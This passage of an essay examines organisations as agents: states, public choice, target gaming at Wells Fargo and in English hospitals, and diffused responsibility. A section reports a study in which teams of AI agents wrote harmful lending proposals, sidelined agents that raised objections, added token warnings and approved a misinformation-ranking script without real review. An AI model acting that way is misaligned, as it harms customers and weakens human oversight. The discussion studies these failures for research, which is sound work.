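Economists have a related worry, the problem of the second best. If one condition for efficiency fails, meeting another may not improve matters. A paper mill with a monopoly keeps prices high by making less paper, so it also produces less waste. If new competitors drove the price down and pollution remained untaxed, people would buy more paper and the river might become more polluted.

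None of this makes it acceptable to do £6 million of harm to save £2 million. The people downstream have a complaint against the mill whether or not the rest of the economy is efficient. But their complaint is that the mill is harming them, and Heath hoped to do without a separate moral principle against harming others.

*Justice Failure* also challenges Heath's approach on equality. The approach leaves equality to the welfare state, but real welfare states fall short of equality just as real markets fall short of efficiency. If managers must make up for a missing pollution tax, it is unclear why they need not make up for inadequate benefits. Heath could answer that the mill causes the pollution but not the poverty. This distinction is plausible, but it again depends on who is responsible for a harm, not on efficiency.

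Competition is a much weaker objection to a duty not to obstruct good laws. A mill that is alone in adopting the clean process pays £2 million that its rivals save. If it merely stops lobbying against a tax on every mill, and the tax passes, its rivals at home will also have to pay the tax or clean up. Foreign mills might still undercut it, unless the government taxed imported paper in the same way.

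## Are states agents, and whose interests do they pursue?

A tax on a paper mill's waste helps the people downstream only if lawmakers pass it and officials collect it. Friedman's division of labour between companies and governments assumes that governments have social aims. But a state is an organisation too. It may have no goals beyond those of the people who run it, and any goals it does have may not be good for the public.

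### Hobbes's artificial person

Thomas Hobbes described the state in *Leviathan* (1651) as an artificial man. He thought a crowd has as many wills as members, but becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative to speak and act for all. The members need not agree about anything else, because the unity lies in the representative, who may be a monarch or an assembly that decides by majority vote.

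Hobbes concluded that subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of wronging them, because they have authorised him and so everything he does counts as their own act. On this view, if a woman's son dies in a pointless war, the war is partly her own act.

Having a representative is not enough to make something an intentional agent. Hobbes wrote that an overseer can represent a bridge. The overseer might sue a careless carter in the bridge's name, but the bridge has no beliefs or goals. A state, unlike a bridge, has members who act on what its representative says. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) builds on this idea, arguing that if an authorised spokesperson declares that a group intends something, and the members then play their parts, the declaration itself gives the group that intention.

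However, Pettit sees a problem with each of Hobbes's two kinds of representative. Under a monarch, there may be no group agent, because the monarch acts as an individual with many helpers. An assembly that votes on each question separately may contradict itself, as List and Pettit's theorem implies. To be an agent in its own right, a state therefore needs some way to reconcile its decisions.

### Wendt's case for state persons

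Scholars of international relations often attribute beliefs and interests to states, but when pressed, many call this a useful fiction. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, replies that theories that treat states as persons work so well that it would be a miracle if states were not really persons. This resembles List's argument from explanation and has the same weakness, since a simplification can also predict well.

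Wendt also argues that a state's intentions are more than its members' intentions. One reason he gives is that the same intention can persist while the people who hold it change. His example, the American invasion of Iraq, is doubtful, because a different president might not have invaded. Britain's commitment to NATO is a better example, because it has lasted through every change of government since 1949. Another reason he gives is that states do things no individual could do alone, such as waging war. This reason is weaker, because many things that take several people do not require a group agent. Wendt himself points out that a war requires both sides to keep fighting, and two enemies are not a single agent.

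The personhood Wendt defends is fairly thin. He thinks a person in the full sense must have intentions, be an organism and be conscious, and that states clearly meet only the first condition. He also separates a state's own capacities from recognition by others, which can make something a legal person but can't give it a working government. Taiwan governs its territory effectively, though most states do not recognise it. Somalia had no effective central government when he was writing, but other states still recognised it.

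*Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), a reply to Wendt, doubts that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent he describes. Perfection seems too strict a standard, since people are inconsistent too. But a government may be so divided that calling it one agent is misleading.

### When the parts pull apart

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case for this view in a 1971 book about the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that much of what governments do comes from departments following their own routines and from bargaining between officials. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without the permission of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was looking for a way out of the crisis. Anyone in Washington who thought Moscow had deliberately ordered the attack was mistaken.

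The next day, though, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles, and the Soviet forces in Cuba dismantled them. The Soviet Union could evidently still make a decision and carry it out. A state may therefore be an agent in some matters and not in others, depending on how reliably its officials act on its decisions.

In *The State*, Pettit (2023) treats rogue officers as a sign that a state is working badly. According to *Pettit, Philip. The State*, a review in the journal *Ethics*, he distinguishes the government, which is the body of officials who run the state's business, from the state, which is the entity in whose name they act.

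Pettit works out what states are for by imagining people of roughly equal power who have no state. He argues that they would develop customs, and then authorities to clarify, change and enforce them, even if nobody planned it. People would benefit because they would know what to expect from each other and from those in office. Pettit concludes that the function of a state is to provide this security through law. Economists tell a similar story about how money would emerge from barter, which helps to explain what money does even if it didn't actually arise that way.

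In Pettit's story, only the members of the most privileged class need to be equals. His example is the barons of Norman England, who could set terms for their king because none of them could rule by force alone. Such a state can perform its function for the barons while treating everyone else terribly. Pettit accepts this and leaves the question of justice to a later book.

Philip Pettit argues that a state should be a single group agent if it is to perform its function well. Its courts should enforce the law its legislature passes, and its soldiers should not act on their own. He calls this "establishing a single voice behind which officials can rally" (quoted in The Irish Times, *The State by Philip Pettit*, 2023). But he also wants to divide power among bodies that check one another, because officials would otherwise find it too easy to put their private interests first.

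Hobbes thought that dividing a state's power between several bodies would create rival sovereigns and lead to civil war. Pettit answers with the example of a state in which one committee proposes laws and another accepts or rejects them. Neither committee has final authority, but together they can produce a single body of law. The sovereign is the whole arrangement, not a separate body beyond the two committees, just as the University of Oxford is not a separate institution left to see after a visitor has seen all the colleges.

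This answers Hobbes as long as each body accepts the other's powers. If one committee starts to issue laws by itself and the police enforce them, the arrangement has broken down. Christopher Zurn complains in his review, *Philip Pettit*, that the book pays little attention to evidence in its claims about how states arose and behave, and plays down their use of coercion and violence. Pettit's argument is mainly about how a state should be organised to do its job. Historians and political scientists would have to establish whether a particular state is organised that way.

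### What failed and divided states lack

When politicians say that "the international community" must stop a massacre, it is often unclear who should act. Erskine (2001) argues in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* that a call to action needs an agent that can respond to it, and that the most effective agents in a crisis are often institutions, such as states. To have moral duties, an institution must be able to deliberate and act, and it must be in a position to carry out the particular duty.

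After Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991, no body could make decisions for the whole country and have them carried out, so for some years Somalia failed Erskine's test and could not be blamed as a state. Other states have a working cabinet but lack money or control of their territory. Suppose such a government resolves to protect a minority in a rebel-held border province but has no troops to send. It has recognised its duty and decided to act on it, so it is a moral agent, but it has an excuse for not protecting the minority. Erskine describes states like this as sovereign only in name.

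Ordinary political division is less serious. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1998 but never ratified it, because the Senate was plainly opposed. The constitution provides that the country does not join in such a case. A state loses its ability to decide when the dispute is about who has authority. Libya has had rival governments for much of the time since 2014. If one of them promised to rescue migrants at sea and the other ordered its coastguard to turn them back, there would be no fact about what Libya had decided.

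### Do citizens share the blame?

If a state is a moral agent and starts an unjust war, Hobbes's theory implies that its citizens are authors of the war. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues for nearly the opposite view in a book published in 2019. Her argument is roughly as follows:

1. Citizens share in a state's culpability only if they are part of the agent that acts.
2. That agent consists of the people with roles in governing, such as ministers and officials.
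3. Ordinary citizens have no such role.
4. Ordinary citizens therefore do not share in the state's culpability.

The second premise is the most controversial. The constitution gives voters a role too, since they can dismiss a government. Lawford-Smith can reply that choosing officials is different from deciding what they do in office. That reply doesn't work for referendums. In 2009 a majority of Swiss voters banned the building of new minarets, and it would be strange to say that only officials made that decision. But most state decisions are not made by referendum, and her claim is about almost all citizens, not every citizen on every occasion. Her claim also leaves people responsible for their own conduct. A newspaper owner who campaigned for the war with stories he knew to be false is to blame for that, whether or not he is part of the state.

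Citizens may have to pay for their state's wrongs even if they are not to blame. If a state owes its neighbour £6 billion for a war and has 30 million taxpayers, they pay £200 each on average, including those who marched against the war. Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, argues that citizens can reasonably take responsibility for wrongs they were not personally involved in. She bases this responsibility on their participation in the state. According to her book *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, most citizens of non-democratic states do not participate in the full sense and so should not pay. But the victims need compensation just as much when a dictator attacked them.

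One can also hold states responsible without deciding whether they are moral agents. Fleming (2017), in *Moral Agents and Legal Persons*, contrasts the theory that states are responsible because they are moral agents, much like human beings, with a functional theory. In the functional theory, roughly, a state is responsible because it is a legal person for which officials act. This explains well why a state's debts and treaties survive a change of government, but not why anybody should feel indignant at the state.

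### What could a government be said to optimise?

A firm's accounts give at least a rough measure of its profit, but governments have no comparable single measure. Suppose ministers are considering whether to close a loss-making dockyard. Closing it would raise national income but lose the governing party a seat at the next election. The government would close the yard if it maximised national income, but keep it open if it maximised its chance of re-election.

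According to public choice theory, which James Buchanan, Gordon Tullock and other economists developed from the 1950s onwards, policy results from officials and voters pursuing their own aims in politics, as they do in markets, so the state has no single objective. Politicians want votes, and William Niskanen argued that the head of a government agency wants a bigger budget, which brings staff, pay and prestige.

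These aims can produce policies that make the country as a whole worse off. For example, three districts of equal size might each want a bridge that costs £12 million and is worth £9 million, all of it to that district. The districts share the cost of every bridge equally through national taxes. The representatives of the first two districts agree to vote for each other's bridges, and both bridges pass by two votes to one. Each of those districts gains £9 million and pays £8 million, a net gain of £1 million. The third district pays £8 million and gets nothing, so the country loses £6 million overall.

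Voters may not prevent this, because each voter has little reason to find out about it. If the better party would make her £1,000 better off, and her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, voting for that party is worth a tenth of a penny to her, which is too little to justify spending ten minutes reading a manifesto.

The same calculation implies that a selfish person would not bother to vote, yet millions do. In American surveys, Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found around 1980 that people's views of the national economy predicted their votes better than their own finances did. Patrick Dunleavy challenged Niskanen's theory of officials in 1991, arguing that senior civil servants often prefer a small policy unit close to ministers and will happily hand over a large service with a large budget. A defender of public choice can reply that these officials are also pursuing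 their own aims, but if any behaviour counts as self-interested, the theory no longer predicts anything. Public choice is most useful as a warning against assuming that a government will correct a market failure just because it could.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory makes more definite predictions. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in a 2003 book. They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power, and that every ruler needs certain essential supporters to do so. These may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship, or nearly half of the voters in a democracy.

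Suppose a ruler has £100 million to spend. He can share it among his essential supporters, or he can use it to bring the whole country clean water worth £300 to each person.

| Essential supporters | Value to each if he shares out the money | Value to each if he provides water |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £100,000 | £300 |
| 1,000,000 | £100 | £300 |

He hands out the money if he has a thousand supporters and provides the water if he has a million. The two options are equally good for him at about 333,000 supporters. He may be equally selfish in both cases, since public goods are the cheaper way to keep supporters when he needs many of them.

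The theory takes its name from the selectorate, the pool of people from whom a ruler can draw supporters. Suppose he needs 1,000 supporters and can choose from a million party members. A supporter who helps a rival to power has perhaps one chance in a thousand of a place in the new regime, so if a place is worth £100,000 a year, she can expect an average of £100 a year from switching sides. The ruler can therefore pay his supporters much less than £100,000 and keep the difference. If the pool held 2,000 people, her chance would be one in two, and he would have to pay more. Rulers therefore benefit from a large pool, which may be why some dictators give everyone a vote and then rig the elections.

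Bueno de Mesquita often uses King Leopold II of Belgium as an example. Belgium prospered and passed social reforms under Leopold, who depended there on an electorate that was broad for the time. In the Congo, which he ruled as a private possession, his agents used murder and mutilation to extract rubber. The ruler was the same, which suggests that institutions made a difference. But racism and distance did too, and ministers and parliament held most of the power in Belgium.

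Robin Burgess and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a study of roads in Kenya. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received about twice as much road spending as others, but this advantage disappeared in periods of democracy, as the theory predicts for a ruler who comes to need more supporters.

The evidence across countries is harder to interpret. Nobody can count essential supporters directly, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues used an index based on factors such as whether the army ran the government and how competitively the country chose its leaders. Much of this is also what people mean by democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the book's method for separating the effects of coalition size and democracy was faulty, and that many of its results did not hold under a better one. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted the criticism of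 their method, ran new tests and reported that coalition size still had the predicted effect for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. But the new tests used the same kind of index, so doubt remains about what it measures.

Singapore and China don't fit the theory well, because both have provided a great deal of schooling and infrastructure under a single dominant party. The number of supporters a ruler needs probably matters, but it leaves a lot unexplained.

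### Olson's settled bandit

The economist Mancur Olson thought that even a ruler who needs hardly anyone's support has a reason to limit what he takes from his subjects. A bandit passing through a village takes everything. If he settles there and robs the same people each year, he gains more by leaving them enough to give them a reason to work.

Suppose people would produce £100 million a year if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax reduces that by £1 million. A ruler who taxes at 100% collects nothing, because nobody works. At 60% he collects £24 million of the £40 million produced. He does best at 50%, where he collects £25 million and his subjects keep the other £25 million. Because he receives half of any extra output, he will also pay for some public works. If an irrigation canal costs £1 million and raises output by £3 million, he collects an extra £1.5 million in tax,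 so he builds it. If it would raise output by only £1.5 million, he would collect just £750,000 and so wouldn't build it, although the country as a whole would benefit.

Olson called this kind of stake an encompassing interest. The larger it is, the more it restrains a ruler. If a ruling group also earns a third of the country's income from its own farms and workshops, its best tax rate in this example falls to 25%, because the tax shrinks its own earnings as well.

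*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's argument to an imagined AI ruler and makes explicit that it depends on the ruler's patience. Suppose the 50% ruler could seize the whole of this year's £50 million, but nobody would then produce anything for him again. If he has a 10% chance of losing power each year, he can expect to collect £250 million in tax over his reign, so he leaves the other half alone. If the chance is 60%, he can expect only about £42 million, so he seizes everything. A bad ruler who expects a coup may therefore take more from his subjects.

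Patience is not enough either. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the country is still very poor. Prosperity can threaten a ruler, because rebels can use trade roads to reach the capital and rich merchants can pay for an army. A ruler may then prefer a large share of a small economy to the risk of losing everything. Even when Olson's argument holds fully, the subjects in the example keep only £25 million, a quarter of what they would produce untaxed.

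### Three voters and no favourite

Rulers may not aim at the public interest. Even those who do must find out what it is, and asking the public does not always give an answer. Suppose a town of three voters has money for only one of three things.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Park | Library | Tax cut |
| Ben | Library | Tax cut | Park |
| Cleo | Tax cut | Park | Library |

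Anna and Cleo prefer the park to the library, Anna and Ben prefer the library to the tax cut, and Ben and Cleo prefer the tax cut to the park. Whatever the town chooses, two of the three voters would rather have something else. If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. A mayor who wants the tax cut can therefore get it by holding the first vote between the park and the library.

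In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society. No such rule always avoids cycles and also meets these conditions:

- It gives a complete ranking whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
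- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

The political scientist William Riker concluded in 1982 that election results cannot reveal a will of the people. Gerry Mackie later reviewed Riker's historical examples and argued that real cycles are very rare. Even if every combination of rankings were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. This makes the problem less serious in practice, but a government can't assume that no important question will produce a cycle.

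Arrow's theorem also concerns only rankings. If Ben badly needs the library and the other two hardly care which option wins, that seems a good reason to build it, but the table does not show how much each person cares. Adding up gains and losses, as in the bypass example, would take Ben's need into account.

Others reply that the public interest consists only of the interests everyone shares. Suppose the mayor proposes a gold statue of himself, which all three voters rank last. The statue is then against the public interest, and so is any other scheme that enriches officials at everyone's expense. On this view, a good deal of bad government is against the public interest, but the choice between the park, the library and the tax cut remains open.

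A procedural theory can settle that choice. If the town draws lots for the order of the votes and the library wins, the library is in the public interest because the town chose it fairly. A different order would have produced a park, but the town has to do something with the money, and a fair procedure at least gives the losers a reason to go along with the result.

### How states differ from firms

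Leaving a state is much harder than switching shops or selling shares. Suppose a nurse pays £2,000 a year more in tax than she would abroad. Moving might cost her £30,000, she would leave her friends and lose her professional licence, and another country would have to let her in. Thompson points out that rulers take less when their subjects can move to a rival, but the pressure comes mostly from those who can afford to go. A state that competes for mobile people may cut taxes for bankers and recover the lost revenue from people like the nurse.

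States can also force people to obey, so a government can make every paper mill in the country clean up at once. The same power lets it conscript and imprison people, which makes it more dangerous than a firm if it pursues the wrong goals or merely those of its officials.

An elected government has the public mandate that Friedman's executive lacked. But voters have to choose between whole programmes. Suppose there are five voters, three issues and two parties, Red and Blue, and everyone votes for the party they agree with on most issues. Three voters agree with Blue on two issues and with Red on one, which is a different issue for each of them. The other two voters agree with Red on everything. Blue wins by three votes to two, but on each issue, three of the five voters prefer Red's policy.

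## Does an organisation of decent members behave decently?

A group can end up with policies or judgements that most of its members reject, as in the discursive dilemma. An organisation's conduct can also fall below its members' own standards. Few bank clerks would forge a customer's signature for their own benefit, and few nurses would choose to leave a patient waiting in an ambulance. But people may do such things at work, or let them happen, when a target has replaced the goal behind it, when each person sees only a small part of the job, or when each thinks refusing would make no difference.

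### When a target replaces the goal

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, pointed out that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. This idea, known as Goodhart's law, applies much more widely. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the number of accounts customers open may be a good sign of how much they like a bank, as long as nobody's pay depends on it. Once someone's pay does, staff will look for ways to raise the number, including some that do nothing for customers.

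In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose a mechanic at the dye works repairs machines and checks the tanks for leaks. The company can count repairs, but it cannot tell a careful check from a glance. The first 20 hours a week on either task are worth £50 an hour to the company, and further hours on the same task are worth £10. On a fixed salary the mechanic is willing to work 40 hours and does not mind how he divides them, so he splits them equally, as the company asks. If the company offers a bonus for repairs, he works longer but spends all his hours on repairs.

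| Pay | Hours on repairs | Hours on tanks | Weekly value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 20 | 20 | £2,000 |
| Salary and repair bonus | 50 | 0 | £1,300 |

The company records far more repairs, but it is £700 a week worse off even before it pays the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. This holds only if the employee is willing to do some work without a bonus. A mechanic who did nothing unless the company paid him for each job would neglect the tanks under either scheme.

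This mechanic does not care which task he does. A more conscientious one might be willing to give up £4 an hour to keep the tanks safe. A bonus of £3 for each hour of repairs would not change what he does, but a bonus of £5 would move him to repairs. A company can therefore hire careful people and still get careless work if it pays them enough for something else.

### Eight products for every household

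The American bank Wells Fargo aimed to sell each customer household eight products, such as current accounts and credit cards, when the average was about six. Branch staff had sales quotas and could lose their jobs for missing them. Many opened accounts that customers had not asked for, sometimes by forging signatures or moving customers' money. By the time regulators fined the bank $185 million in 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years for improper sales. It later estimated that staff might have opened up to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts since 2009. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

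The false accounts brought in very little money. The bank's first refunds of fees on them came to about $2.6 million. The quota had replaced even the bank's own goal of profit, because managers counted products without checking whether anybody used them.

At first the bank's leaders blamed dishonest individuals, but a 2017 report for its independent directors put much of the blame on the sales system. Some managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Staff in many branches therefore had to choose between cheating and failing. The quotas probably also drove out some decent staff, since people who refused to cheat were more likely to miss their targets and leave.

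### Waiting times in England

Between 2001 and 2005 the English health service rated each hospital and ambulance service from zero to three stars, based largely on a few targets. Chief executives whose organisations got zero stars risked losing their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004. However, some hospitals made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some late times to bring them under the limit. Some services classed under 10% of their calls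 as life-threatening and others over 50%. Differences between patients probably can't explain such a wide range.

In the worst case, much like that of the mechanic's neglected tanks, an eye hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, for which it had no target. At least 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood describe "reactive gamers", who broadly share the goals behind a target but will manipulate the figures if they have a reason and an opportunity. Many patients did wait less under the targets, but nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was real, because the organisations supplied the figures on which the government judged them and nobody audited those figures systematically.

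### Eight people and eight mice

Targets give people a reason to behave badly, but a group can also weaken its members' reasons for behaving well without setting any target. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money to agree to the killing of mice. Some participants decided alone whether one mouse would die. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight mice in a group died if even one member chose the money. A significantly larger share of people chose to kill in the groups than alone. An early version of the study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, 2013), reported that people were more likely to choose killing the less they thought their own choice mattered, and that many more mice died under the group rule.

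Many more mice would have died when people decided in groups than when they decided alone, even if being in a group had changed nobody's mind. Suppose a quarter of people would kill a mouse for the money. If everyone decides alone, a quarter of the mice die. Now suppose the same people form random groups of eight, and all eight of a group's mice die if any member chooses the money. About 90% of the groups will contain at least one such member, so about 90% of the mice die.

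The thought that the mice will probably die anyway is often a worse excuse than it seems. If each of the other seven members has a one-in-four chance of choosing the money, there is only a 13% chance that they all refuse, leaving the outcome to the eighth member. But her refusal would then save all eight mice, so on average it saves about one, the same as if she had decided alone. The excuse is much better if each of the others has a one-in-two chance of choosing the money, because her refusal then saves only a sixteenth of a mouse on average.

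Employees are in a similar position when they know that a colleague will sign the order if they do not. The more reliably a company replaces anyone who refuses to carry out a bad policy, the less difference one employee's refusal makes. Such a company controls what happens in Pettit's sense. A responsibility gap can also arise this way.

### Lying in pairs

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 34 manuscripts, with 10,923 participants, on groups that could earn more by lying. In the most common task, one player rolls a die in private and reports the number to a partner, who then privately rolls another die and reports the result. If the two reports match, both players usually get paid, and higher numbers pay more. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time. In the experiments that paid both players for a match, the second players reported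 one 52% of the time on average. Pairs reported a double six in 28% of rounds, ten times as often as expected by chance.

Partners also influenced each other. A third of the second players claimed a match in every round, but about two-thirds did so when the first player had claimed a six in every round.

To compare different tasks, Leib and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is the result expected from honest groups and 100 is the most a group could gain by lying. The average was 36, which means little by itself because the experiments varied so much. The dice task averaged 33, while a task in which groups could exaggerate how many puzzles they had solved averaged only 9. In *Meaningless Means #3*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) criticise another meta-analysis of lying for the same reason, as it combined tasks such as coin flips and die rolls. The average also compares groups with honest reporting,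 so it doesn't show that groups are worse than individuals. Leib and colleagues cite three other studies for the claim that people lie more together than alone.

Groups in these experiments scored about 17 points lower on dishonesty when their lies took money from other participants or a charity, rather than only from the experimenters. This restraint may be weaker in large organisations, where members often never see the people they harm. The members' own standards also matter. In one experiment that first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules, pairs of rule-followers scored 16 and pairs of rule-breakers scored 41. Decent members make a group behave better, but even the rule-followers were not completely honest.

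### Teams of AI agents

In the mouse and dice experiments, everyone in a group knew what was at stake. In a company, one person may forecast the profits from a product while another reads the complaints about it. It is difficult to measure how much harm this division of work does, because employees who did a whole project alone would remember it when they repeated it as a company. Researchers can compare working alone with working as a company by using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they can start many fresh copies of the same model.

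*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The research group includes several researchers at the AI company Anthropic. Each agent is a copy of a model with instructions and a role. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which American agencies had punished companies, including Wells Fargo. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent wrote the final proposal. The single agent got the same request and a list of roles, and was told to simulate a discussion between them.

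Several other language models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for ethics. The ethics grade covered discrimination, privacy and personal safety, among other criteria drawn from the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The other two tasks were to write software, and the researchers measured the results directly. A program that recommended news scored worse on ethics the more false stories it recommended, and a program that decided which hospital patients to treat scored worse the more cases of sepsis it missed.

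With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, the teams did better than single agents on business value and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they more often refused the request or proposed something else entirely, which earned a high ethics grade. Excluding these refusals reduced the gap by only about a fifth, to 2.27 points.

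The researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from a team. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents an average of 0.72 and the teams 0.38, a somewhat smaller gap than the AI graders' 0.85 and 0.42. The human raters were not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of minorities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these people and suggested fairer products. Its proposal scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team of agents proposed looking for customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and designing loans to keep them borrowing. Some of the team's agents raised ethical concerns, but these led mainly to a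 plan for paperwork to help the bank defend itself against regulators. The team's proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

Shen and colleagues looked for causes in what the agents wrote. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without mentioning ethics. Some agents ignored emails that raised objections and then left the objectors out of later emails. Others added a warning to a harmful proposal when they could have rejected it.

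In one run of the news task, divided work went wrong even though no agent set out to do harm. One agent wrote in the team's documentation that the program should minimise misinformation, but another wrote code that ranked stories higher if they seemed likely to be false. Neither had seen the other's work. False stories made up 88% of the program's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. This may have been an ordinary programming mistake, but a single agent that wrote both parts would have been more likely to notice it.

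Review by a colleague did not prevent such failures. In the software teams, the reviewing agents mostly ran existing tests and approved what they received. In one run, an agent that had designed a balanced way of ranking stories approved another agent's script that favoured false ones. Shen and colleagues say that simple review does not close the gap, but they report no experiment that adds reviewers to a team and measures the difference. The review in their records was weak, and a reviewer who could see the whole task might do better.

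Results for four other models varied:

- Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, had almost no gap on most tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14.
- Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps, most clearly when the researchers told the agents to ignore ethics.
- OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no general gap, because single agents and teams both scored badly on ethics.
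- OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini had no general ethics gap either, and its teams often did worse on business value because the agents failed to send emails in the right format.

Working in a team therefore does not always make agents behave worse. The experiment is good evidence that it can, because the single agents and the teams used the same model. But the researchers chose scenarios that would tempt an agent to do wrong, and they designed the software tasks so that no program could fully meet both goals. They claim only that the gaps between single agents and teams in some models are enough reason to test teams separately from individual models.

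### When procedures help

Nearly all the mice would have survived under a rule that a group's eight mice died only if all eight members chose the money. If a quarter of people would choose it, fewer than one group in 65,000 would kill its mice. People might behave differently under that rule, perhaps because they expected somebody else to refuse. But the example shows that a procedure can make a group behave much better or much worse than its average member.

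Surgical checklists apply a similar idea in hospitals. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported a study of eight hospitals around the world that had introduced one. Before the first cut, everyone in the operating theatre had to stop, give their name and role, confirm the patient and the operation, and go over what might go wrong. This gave a junior nurse a moment to speak up, and let each person hear what the others knew. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications from 11% to 7%.

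The study compared each hospital only with its own earlier results, so other changes may have contributed. A later study found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% after more than a hundred hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists. One possible reason is that there was less room for improvement. Another is that the hospitals had to publish how often they completed the checklist, which gave busy staff a reason to tick the boxes without having the conversation.

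## How far does the comparison with AI systems hold?

People compare organisations with AI systems to support three different claims. Some philosophers hold that a company and an AI system can be the same kind of agent, made of different materials. Some critics of business go further, saying that large companies already are AI systems that have escaped control. And some economists, lawyers and computer scientists think that experience with employees and companies can help people to control AI. These claims need separate arguments, because a company could be the same kind of agent as an AI system and do no harm, and a lesson about drafting contracts could be useful to engineers even if no company were an agent.

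### People as hardware

List's definition of an intentional agent leaves open what the agent is made of, so he recognises three kinds of hardware for agency: biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in organisations. On this view, a company is an AI system that runs on people. At the dye works, the engineers' reports serve as sensors, and the board's voting rule serves as a program that combines their readings. List adds that if some companies are morally responsible for what they do, responsible artificial systems already exist.

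He also notes that companies are made up of people, whereas AI systems are only built by them. When the board of the dye works judged that dumping was wrong, a director who understood moral language had proposed the motion. An AI system has no members to do this for it. List replies that different mechanisms can produce the same ability. This is right in principle, but it means that evidence about companies cannot establish that a particular AI system can weigh moral reasons. That would require testing the system itself.

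In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and companies were the first artificial agents, which people built to do what individuals could not and then allowed to run much of their lives. "First" needs some qualification, since churches and universities made collective decisions long before the modern state. Runciman's history is still relevant to AI because companies and states pay for most of its development and will use AI for the goals they already pursue.

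### Are companies already superintelligences?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned the whole earth into a means of making them. In a 2017 article for Common Dreams, the writer Jeremy Lent argued that people who fear such a machine have overlooked the corporation, which already fits the description. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, makes a similar case and borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of companies as "slow AIs". Put together, their argument is roughly this:

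1. Something much more capable than individual people, with a goal that gives no weight to human welfare, is a grave danger to humanity.
2. Large companies are much more capable than individual people.
3. Large companies pursue profit, and human welfare matters to them only as far as it affects profit.
4. The people who run large companies do not keep them in check.
5. Large companies are therefore already the danger that people fear from superintelligent AI.

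Some people who fear superintelligence reject this argument, and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing is a good test of their objections.

Premise 2 is true of some tasks. No engineer could design an airliner alone, but thousands of them can divide the work. Other tasks are harder to divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people in a single game in which they voted on each of their moves. Companies' big decisions are often more like chess than like designing an airliner. At least one Boeing employee understood a risk in the 737 Max better than the company did. The plane had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and in 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether a faulty sensor would make this dangerous. Boeing kept the design, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

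Lent supports the premise with a different kind of evidence, that 69 of the world's 100 largest economies are companies. Being large does not make a company clever, and lists like this usually compare companies' sales with governments' revenue, neither of which measures the size of an economy.

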